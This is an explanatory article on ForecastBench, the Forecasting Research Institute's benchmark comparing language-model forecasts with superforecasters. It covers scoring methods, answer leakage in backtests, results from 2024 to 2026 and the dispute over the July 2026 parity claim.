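# ForecastBench and the comparison of language models with superforecasters

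## How ForecastBench works and what it found in 2024

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well artificial intelligence predicts the future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in 2024. Every two weeks, FRI asks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold until March. Once the outcomes are known, FRI scores the estimates and ranks the models on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard also includes one entry for members of the public and one for superforecasters, people who have been very accurate in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly ahead of the models. In July 2026 FRI reported that several AI systems had likely matched the superforecasters, but Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputes what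 that result shows.

### Who the superforecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest between five university groups. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research wing, funded them between 2011 and 2015 to predict hundreds of events, from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that one group, the Good Judgment Project, gathered forecasts from volunteers all over the world and won every year. Most of the volunteers were not professionals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer.

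After the first year, the project grouped its 60 most accurate people, roughly the top 2%, into elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) already called the members of these teams "super forecasters".

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters mostly kept their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. The top 2% of a large group, picked after the fact, will include some lucky people, whose accuracy should fall the following year. The researchers put the lasting accuracy down partly to ability and partly to practice, motivation and working with other good forecasters. Working with others seems to matter a good deal. Mellers and colleagues report that when the project randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone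 or in teams, the teams were more accurate in all four years.

### The Brier score

In 2024 ForecastBench used the Brier score, which was also the standard measure in the IARPA contest. For a forecast f between 0 and 1, and an outcome o that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (f − o)², averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who says 50% to every question gets 0.25.

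Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict whether a central bank will cut interest rates (it does) and whether a strike will go ahead (it doesn't). Ana says 80% and 30%. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Ben says 95% and 60%, so his scores are 0.0025 and 0.36, for an average of 0.181. Ben's score is better than Ana's by less than 0.04 on the rate cut, but worse by 0.27 on the strike, where he leans slightly the wrong way.

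The squaring also makes honesty the best policy. Someone who really believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30. (FRI has since adjusted its scoring so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.)

### Why the questions have to be about the future

Backtesting means testing a forecaster on questions about events that have already happened. The answers are known, so researchers can score a new model the same day. But language models are trained on large amounts of text from the web, which may contain the answers, so a model could score well by remembering them.

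Researchers usually try to plug the hole by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text supposedly stops. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected reasons to distrust this. Developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users, and later text can slip in when a company fine-tunes the model. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers' prompt put the cutoff in November instead, the model produced the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting on 15 November. (It may have been a good guess, they concede, since people were already discussing the visit in October.)

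A backtest can leak answers through its choice of questions as well as through the model's training text. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the answer could be known only if she had already died. Because a backtest can only include questions with known answers, a model that can infer the date of the test can deduce "no" without considering the Queen's health.

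Letting a model search the web makes leakage in backtests worse, even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 old questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and used Google's date filter to try to fetch only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. A 2016 article on North Korean missiles, for example, had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. The model they tested had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than forecasting 50% on every question, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. The second score comes from 93 questions that they chose because the answer had leaked, so the average effect over a whole backtest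 would be smaller.

Even a faint leak distorts the score, because the score squares the forecast's error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, which multiplies the score by (1 − w)². For example, if the leak-free forecast was 40% and the event happened, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome makes it 70% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09 (lower is better).

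Researchers usually check for such contamination by testing whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on those from after it. Zhang and Stadie similarly compared older and newer ForecastBench questions, but used only questions whose answers came at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have leaked. Four of five leading models still did better on the older questions. A model legitimately has more information about the months close to its cutoff, and this advantage looks the same as leakage in the scores. Zhang and Stadie still support using backtests, because a researcher can estimate the leak and subtract it with a reliable cutoff date or a second model known to be clean on the same questions.

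FRI took the simpler approach of asking only about events that have not happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. This prevents leaked answers but not leaked forecasts, another problem that Paleka and colleagues raise. If people have already posted their probabilities on a public site, a model can match the humans by copying them.

### The original design

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an almost fully automated system that updates a bank of questions from nine sources every night.

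| Source | What it supplies | Questions in the bank, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Prediction market | 915 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 722 |
| Manifold Markets | Prediction market | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting platform | 18 |
| ACLED | Counts of protests, riots and armed conflict | 3,220 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Market prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Tables such as chess ratings and sports records | 428 |
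| FRED | US economic statistics | 166 |
| DBnomics | Public data series, such as French weather records | 52 |

The first four sources supply *market questions*, which a crowd of people has already forecast. The system gives priority to heavily traded questions, since these tend to be better written. The other five sources supply *dataset questions*, which the system generates by inserting a data series into a template. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from the September 2025 round. A market question from Manifold asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A dataset question built from Wikipedia asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400m individual medley record a month later.

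Every other Sunday the system drew 1,000 questions. The targets were equal numbers from each source and an even spread of topics within each source. (By autumn 2025, each round had only 500 questions.) Karger and colleagues then sampled 200 of the 1,000 for people to answer. The system fixed the questions ten days before forecasts were due, to leave time for the human surveys. Teams entering models received them only 24 hours before the deadline, which was too little time to answer them all by hand.

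Forecasters give one probability for each market question, for the final outcome, and eight for each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. One dataset question from July 2024 was whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, northern France, would be higher on each of those dates than on the day the forecasts were due. Because January is colder than July there, a forecaster can put the 180-day probability near zero. For many dataset questions, understanding base rates and trends helps more than reading the news.

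Half of the 1,000 were *combination questions*, each a pair of ordinary questions from the same source. The forecaster had to give probabilities for four outcomes: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. FRI wanted to see whether models account for connections between events, such as a recession and a record high on the stock market. These questions multiplied the workload, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) put at about 11,250 probabilities per model per round in their conference slides.

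Each question came with a *freeze value*, recorded on the day the system drew the set. For a dataset question, this is the latest figure in the series (17.95°C at Abbeville). For a market question, it is the crowd's current forecast. Karger and colleagues ran the models both with and without freeze values. Including them matters a lot on market questions, where the freeze value is already a decent answer. People saw freeze values too. An example survey screen, on whether a politician would blame an election defeat on a deepfake, shows the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 29% underneath the question. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between people and the models that also had the crowd forecast.

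The system scored forecasts every night. For dataset questions, it looked up the latest data when each resolution date arrived. Market questions can stay open for years, so until one closed, the system scored forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast, on the theory that crowds become more accurate over time. This is a reasonable stopgap, though it favors forecasters who stay near the crowd. If a model skipped a question, the system filled in 50% for a dataset question and the crowd forecast for a market question.

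The overall score gives equal weight to the mean score on dataset questions and the mean score on market questions. The 2024 comparison with people included 422 scored dataset forecasts and 76 scored market forecasts, so each market forecast counted between five and six times as much as a dataset forecast.

### The people

For the public's forecasts, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid survey work. Each person took a short introductory survey, then spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from the 200, and was paid $10. Every question got at least 40 answers, and 49 on average. Three quarters of the participants were under 35, and nearly a third lived in South Africa.

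The 39 superforecasters had nine days to make their forecasts. Each was guaranteed $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. They too started by answering 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, the researchers moved them into a group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question, and answer extra ones. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and about eight did on average.

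Each group's entry on the leaderboard is its median forecast on each question. "The superforecasters" in what follows therefore means the middle view of about eight well-paid people who had been able to talk it over. No individual superforecaster earned that score, and the gap between them and the public reflects time, money and discussion as well as talent. (Critics went after this baseline in 2026.)

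### The results

The forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, and the published figures cover dates up to 180 days later, in January 2025. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models in several set-ups. In the simplest, the model just gave a number. In the "scratchpad" version, the researchers prompted it to rephrase the question, list reasons for and against, and check itself for overconfidence before answering. Other versions added freeze values, news articles or both. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the scratchpad prompt, performed best.

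| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| No skill: 50% on dataset questions, the crowd forecast on market questions | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

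Superforecasters were well ahead, but even their forecasts were far from perfect. A forecaster who put 69% on the true outcome every time would score 0.096, and one who put 65% on it would score about 0.122.

The public and the best model, Claude, tied overall. Claude did better on dataset questions, where knowing roughly how often things change helps a lot, and the public did better on market questions.

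On market questions, the crowd forecast alone (bottom row) scored 0.073, which is as good as the superforecasters and far better than Claude's 0.107. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring rule, which judges forecasts on open questions by how closely they match the later crowd forecast. But Claude's prompt included a crowd forecast only slightly older than the one in the bottom row. Claude would probably have scored better by repeating that forecast than by adjusting it.

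Karger and colleagues tested whether the superforecasters' lead was real by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the questions at random many times to estimate how often a gap that size would appear if the two forecasters were equally good. The probability was less than one in a thousand, both for the lead over the public and for the lead over the best model. The margins of error still overlap, at 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude. These ranges are wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others for everybody. Comparing forecasters question by question removes that noise.

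The test assumes that the questions are independent, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption looks weakest for economics and business, which made up over a third of the scored forecasts and had the widest gap, with superforecasters at 0.134 and Claude at 0.224. Many of the bank's questions on that topic are about market prices, and a broad rally would resolve many of them the same way, so one correct forecast of the market's direction could be counted many times. Claude was slightly ahead on environment and energy (0.126 against 0.141) and on forecasts 90 days out (0.151 against 0.172), and it beat the superforecasters on 31% of individual questions. The superforecasters' overall lead is probably still real, given its size and the variety of the other topics, but "less than one in a thousand" overstates the certainty.

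News did not help, which surprised people. In the set-ups with news, a model wrote search queries, software fetched recent articles, and another model summarised them. Claude scored 0.136 without the articles and 0.139 with them. When it also had the crowd forecast, adding news changed its score from 0.122 to 0.127. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, improved a little in one pairing and got slightly worse in another. Current information may still be useful for forecasting, because these results cover only one way of feeding articles to the models of 2024. The summaries came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model even then, and some questions were about things seldom in the news, such as a temperature or a chess rating.

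The models did worst on combination questions. On a set that mixed these with ordinary questions, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The human scores call for caution because no human answered a combination question. Karger and colleagues calculated those forecasts by multiplying people's probabilities for the two events, which assumes the events are independent. For example, forecasts of 60% for one event and 30% for the other give 18% for both, 42% for only the first, 12% for only the second, and 28% for neither.

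The ForecastBench paper points out that multiplying people's separate forecasts puts them at a disadvantage, since a person asked directly could have allowed for the connection between the events. But the multiplication also helps people, because it does the arithmetic for them and guarantees four probabilities that add up to 100%, while the models had to produce all four themselves. The baseline score is also lower. Exactly one of the four possibilities comes true, so a forecaster with no information who gives each 25% scores about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on an ordinary question. The human scores fell accordingly when the combinations were included, but Claude's rose from 0.122 to 0.131. A model that had multiplied its own two answers would have had the same help as the humans, so part of the gap looks like a failure at elementary probability rather than at foreseeing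 events.

On the full set of 1,000 questions, which only the models answered, Claude came first with a score of 0.123. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.126, too close for the test to separate them. Models that users rated higher in general conversation also tended to forecast better. Karger and colleagues drew a trend line through the models' scores to project when a model would match the superforecasters.

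## How models gained on the superforecasters, 2024 to early 2026

For their 2024 projections, Karger and colleagues plotted each model's Brier score against its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, and then against the amount of computing used to train it. They extended the trend line in each plot to the superforecasters' score to find the rating, or the amount of computing, at which a model should match the superforecasters. The projections did not give a year, so anyone who wanted one had to guess separately how fast ratings and computing would grow.

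To project when models would match the superforecasters, FRI had to compare models released over several years with superforecasters who had made all their forecasts in July 2024. But the newer models were answering entirely different questions from the ones the superforecasters had answered.

### Scoring forecasters on different questions

A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster gets. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 77% of the variation in seven models' scores on a set of ForecastBench questions to the questions and only 3% to the models. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, but a weak forecaster with easy questions can outscore a strong one with hard questions.

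FRI's solution is the *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the formula:

adjusted score = (f − o)² − γ + γ̄

Here γ is the difficulty of the question and γ̄ is the average difficulty of all questions. Adding the average back keeps the scores on the familiar scale, where always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

For market questions, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, (m − o)², where m is the market price on the day forecasts are due and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Ana answers only a hard question, about an event that had a low market price but happened, and Ben answers only an easy one, about an event that had a price close to 1 and also happened. The average difficulty is 0.08.

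| | Market price | Forecast | Raw score | Difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (hard question) | 30% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| Ben (easy question) | 95% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0875 |

Ben's raw score is far better than Ana's, but Ana beat the market and Ben didn't, so Ana comes out ahead after the adjustment. (A score can fall below zero on a single question. The leading entries' averages are all positive.)

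Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores, using a *two-way fixed-effects model*:

score of forecaster i on question j = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + error

In this equation, μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how much worse than average the forecaster is, and γⱼ is how much harder than average the question is. A regression finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

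Older models make it possible to compare the superforecasters with new models that never answered the same questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on the questions both answered in 2024, and a new model beats the same older model by 0.02 on questions from 2025. The superforecasters then lead the new model by an estimated 0.01.

This only works if the older model forecasts as well in 2025 as it did in 2024. A model whose training text stops in 2023 becomes increasingly out of date on current events, and if its forecasts get worse, the new model looks better than it is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that FRI therefore leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

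The market adjustment doesn't depend on these links, but it assumes that a question that is hard for the market is equally hard for everyone else. Across 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's score was worse by 0.1, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.1 therefore gives slightly too much credit to anyone who got unusually hard questions. The superforecasters' questions were not unusual enough for this to matter, and correcting for it changes their adjusted score by less than 0.001.

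FRI also ran simulations to see how well different scores recover the correct ranking when forecasters answer different questions. Dominus cites the results from FRI's technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger. The difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for a score that compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

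### The October 2025 results and the copied prices

FRI published its first results with the new score in October 2025. The superforecasters were still first, with 0.081. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model, with 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years before it, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place a year earlier to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. They thought models could do better than these results showed, because FRI ran them with simple prompts and no access to news.

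GPT-4.5 was also the best model on market questions, even though several newer models had joined since its release. It was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions, and had a median distance from them of half a percentage point. Repeating prices earns a good score because markets are accurate, but that score is weak evidence of the model's own ability to forecast. A model with web access could do even better by looking up the current price, since the one in the prompt is about ten days old.

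Copying market prices also hides progress, because even a mediocre model can score well by repeating an accurate price. On market questions, the best models' scores improved by 0.015 a year when the models could see prices and by 0.036 a year when they couldn't.

FRI now ranked models on two leaderboards. The *Baseline leaderboard* covers models as released, without tools or market prices, to track the progress of the models themselves. The *Tournament leaderboard* allows any method, including search, fine-tuning, combining models, and using the market price. The comparison with superforecasters uses the Tournament leaderboard because the superforecasters also saw the market prices.

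A new entry waits 50 days before it appears on the Tournament leaderboard, so that enough questions can resolve. Rankings on market questions are still only fairly stable at that point. Dominus reports that in FRI's analysis, about 70% of the entries in the top quarter at 50 days stayed there. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a *Preliminary leaderboard* that gives quicker results. It ranks entries on dataset questions alone once at least 225 of those questions have resolved, usually about ten days after the forecasts.

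### An early claim of parity

In November 2025 a team outside FRI announced in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) that its system had caught up with the superforecasters. The system had a model research each question several times independently. Another model then read all the reasoning, ran its own searches to settle disagreements, and gave the final forecast. On two past ForecastBench rounds the system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median, and the team called it "indistinguishable from superforecasters". In one of those rounds, July 2024, the system answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison needed no difficulty adjustment.

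This was a backtest, so answers could have leaked to the models through their training text or web searches. Alur and colleagues checked the search results and found leaks in 1.65% of them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses.

A small share of leaked search results can affect a larger share of questions, because a system reads many results for each one. Murphy ran a similar backtest with several layers of filtering, and a second model judged that 1.5% of the remaining results contained leaked information. These results appeared in 14 of the 200 audited questions, or 7%.

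A small amount of leakage could produce a lead of 0.003. Suppose leaks affected 7% of the AIA Forecaster's questions too, and moved each of those forecasts halfway to the true outcome, which cuts the Brier score on them by three quarters. If those questions were of average difficulty, the system would have scored about 0.114 without leaks, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Nobody knows whether the leaks had that large an effect, but the margin is too small to rule it out.

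Developers can also adjust a system until it does well on old questions. Karger and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers have financial reasons to exaggerate their systems' accuracy, and that this kind of overfitting is hard to catch.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, comparing the system with market prices rather than superforecasters on 64 prediction markets. They acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. *AI forecasting in 2026* concluded that no claim of parity had yet ruled out leakage or chance, though it rated this team's effort the best.

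### Outside teams enter the tournament

FRI opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds (2025), in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, invited entries using any method based on language models. Teams don't have to publish their code.

By January 2026 two outside teams were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of all the models FRI ran itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds (2026), in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, asked both teams how they had done it.

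Elon Musk's company xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and let it search the web, search the social network X, and run Python code. The model made eight forecasts, and xAI averaged them.

Cassi, a forecasting company, built a more elaborate system. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models (here OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. On market questions, if the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

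This last step, selectively deferring to the market, improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01. Without it, Cassi would have been about 0.027 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.017.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI changed its main published score. The superforecasters then had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and the best models had 0.103, and few people can say whether that is a large gap. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, blamed the units, which are squared probabilities. Their *Brier Index* takes the square root and turns the scale around, so that higher is better:

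Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best models 67.9%. Someone who gave a probability of 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't would match the superforecasters' score.

The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. A forecaster who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would favor the correct outcome every time, but would have an index of just 51%.

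FRI first described the index as *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this was wrong, and FRI published a correction. With a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can then expect an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but 70% by forecasting 100%.

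The incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows, because FRI averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. In FRI's example with ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to forecasting honestly, and ForecastBench entries answer hundreds of questions. The correction didn't affect the rankings, since a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

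Scores from different dates are not comparable, which is a bigger practical problem. The formula adds back the average difficulty of all questions, and that average changes as more questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, even though they had made no new forecasts and their performance relative to the market had not changed. The questions had become harder on average.

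Comparing entries on the same day is safer. These were the leading scores on 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces:

| Entry | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 63.9% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Cassi | 61.5% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with the crowd forecast but no search | 61.5% | 75.6% | 67.8% |
| Grok 4.20 (preview) | 61.8% | 75.2% | 67.8% |
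| GPT-5, with the crowd forecast but no search | 61.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same as both outside systems, though it gave a single answer and looked nothing up. Either searching and combining forecasts added little accuracy, or Gemini 3 Pro made up for doing neither by being a newer model.

The models trailed the superforecasters by more on market questions than on dataset questions, even though they could see the market prices. FRI runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus calculated in August 2026 that the median index was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question.

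The superforecasters' lead on market questions was also based on only 56 resolved questions. The 95% confidence interval for their score on those questions ran from 76.3% to 85.8%, and Cassi's score of 75.8% was just below it.

### When would a model catch up?

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues began projecting when language models would match superforecasters. They drew a straight line through the best models' scores over time and extended it to the superforecasters' score. They presented the projection as a way to settle a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who had said on a podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. FRI repeated the projection as new results came in.

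| Published | Scale | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The projected date for overall parity is later than the dates for the two types of question. In October 2025, for example, FRI projected parity in March 2026 on market questions and in June 2026 on dataset questions. The overall date is probably later because a model needs to be good at both types to match the superforecasters overall, and GPT-4.5 led on market questions while o3 led on dataset questions.

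The two projections from March 2026 use the same results and differ only in whether they fit a straight line to the Brier score or to the index. Lowering the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.11 raises the index by 1.5 points, while lowering it from 0.09 to 0.08 raises the index by 1.7, so steady progress in the Brier score looks like accelerating progress in the index. A straight line through the index leaves out that acceleration and reaches the superforecasters two months later. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence about which scale shows more linear progress.

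They also warned that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, which rests on a few models over about two years. The intervals assume that progress will stay linear. Progress could slow down, since the last improvements may be the hardest, or a new kind of system could speed it up. The superforecasters' score is also uncertain. In April 2026 the 95% interval for their overall index ran from 69.2% to 72.7%. The best models had gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025, so at that pace they would need almost a year and a half to get from the bottom of that interval to the top.

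FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. In the fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

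FRI's blog post called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many superforecasters expected an early win for AI because of how the test works. The human score dates from 2024, and many questions are on topics like weather and share prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. FRI also tests many systems every two weeks, so, as one respondent wrote, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another superforecaster disagreed and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

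Good Judgment has a commercial interest, and it quotes a handful of respondents without counting how many agreed with them. But FRI's full report contained similar caveats, which the blog post reduced to a remark that the significance of the milestone "is debated". The superforecasters could also predict an early date for the milestone and think that reaching it would mean little, without contradicting themselves. Less than five months after the survey came out, FRI reported that several systems had probably caught up.

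## The parity result of July 2026 and the dispute over it

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Earlier that month the blogger Scott Alexander had written that AI superforecasters now existed, and FRI was checking the claim against its Tournament leaderboard. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first, but its lead over the best systems was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

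FRI gave a p-value for each system, which is the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if the system were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a lead real.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first from a named team to do so. An anonymous entry did too. FRI thought this mattered more than the result on dataset questions, where AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May. Dataset questions suit language models because they involve looking up figures and working out base rates, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

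On the Preliminary leaderboard, which covers dataset questions only, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The top three came from the company Torchcast. Early leads can fade. Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one still was in April. Seventeen at once is harder to attribute to luck, even if some are variants of the same system.

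### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good. Suppose a coin lands heads 12 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time, so the tosses don't show that the coin is biased. But a coin with a 60% chance of heads would also give 12 heads on average.

DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 leaves the size of the gap very uncertain. If the chance errors roughly follow a bell curve, the superforecasters' true lead could be nearly three times the measured one, or DeepMind could be slightly ahead. The evidence for parity is better for Cassi. With its p-value of 0.41, the data fit a small lead for Cassi nearly as well as a small lead for the superforecasters.

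Showing that two forecasters are equal takes a different test. The researcher decides in advance what gap is too small to matter, such as one point on the Brier Index, and checks that the whole margin of error for the difference falls within it. FRI reported no such test, and the systems would probably have failed one with a one-point limit. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' score alone was 3.5 points wide in April. It is wide partly because market questions make up half of the overall score, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, compared with 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

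A model described as "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters can still trail them by a gap that most people would call real. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), a company blog post about its own model, gives the 6 July scores as 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's Foresight-v3. Foresight-v3 was among the systems within the superforecasters' margin of error. The best models gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025, and at that rate the 1.6-point gap is about eight months of progress.

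FRI itself acknowledged much of this. It warned that many of the margins of error overlap substantially, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also conceded that the comparison, which depends on forecasts from 2024, grows less reliable over time.

### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which objects mainly that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The company's Warren Hatch had asked FRI about the overlap between the two sets of questions. He reports in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that FRI confirmed there was no overlap for the newer models and outside entries.

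How much this matters depends on the type of question. For dataset questions, FRI has to link the superforecasters to today's systems through older models that overlapped with both, and every link adds error. Market questions don't need these links because FRI compares each forecaster with the market on the same questions, but this assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Cassi's score understates its achievement if prediction markets have become more accurate since then, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. Neither side offered evidence in July on whether market accuracy had changed.

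Good Judgment also argues that developers now know the data sources and question templates, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Developers can build a system that is especially good at forecasting, say, French temperatures and chess ratings, even though they can't look up the answers in advance. This is a reasonable worry about the dataset half of the score.

The company's account of how the superforecasters worked is less convincing. In July it wrote that they had been "working largely alone, with minimal updating", and in April that they "did not work in teams". They were not in the standing teams that Good Judgment uses, and they had a lot of questions to get through, but "largely alone" is misleading because about half of the nine days was the group stage that Karger and colleagues ran, with shared forecasts and discussion.

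The superforecasters made their final forecasts by 21 July 2024 and could not change them when the news changed. The AI systems can't revise a submitted forecast either. A contest that allowed updates might suit people better, or it might suit a system that can reread the news every hour.

Good Judgment says that even its most basic paid projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, while ForecastBench averaged about eight. Eight more would probably help only a little. If forecasters' individual errors are independent, averaging eight forecasts removes seven eighths of the variance from those errors, and averaging 16 removes fifteen sixteenths. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share. Good Judgment's other methods, such as weighting forecasters and assigning people to attack the group's reasoning, might help more.

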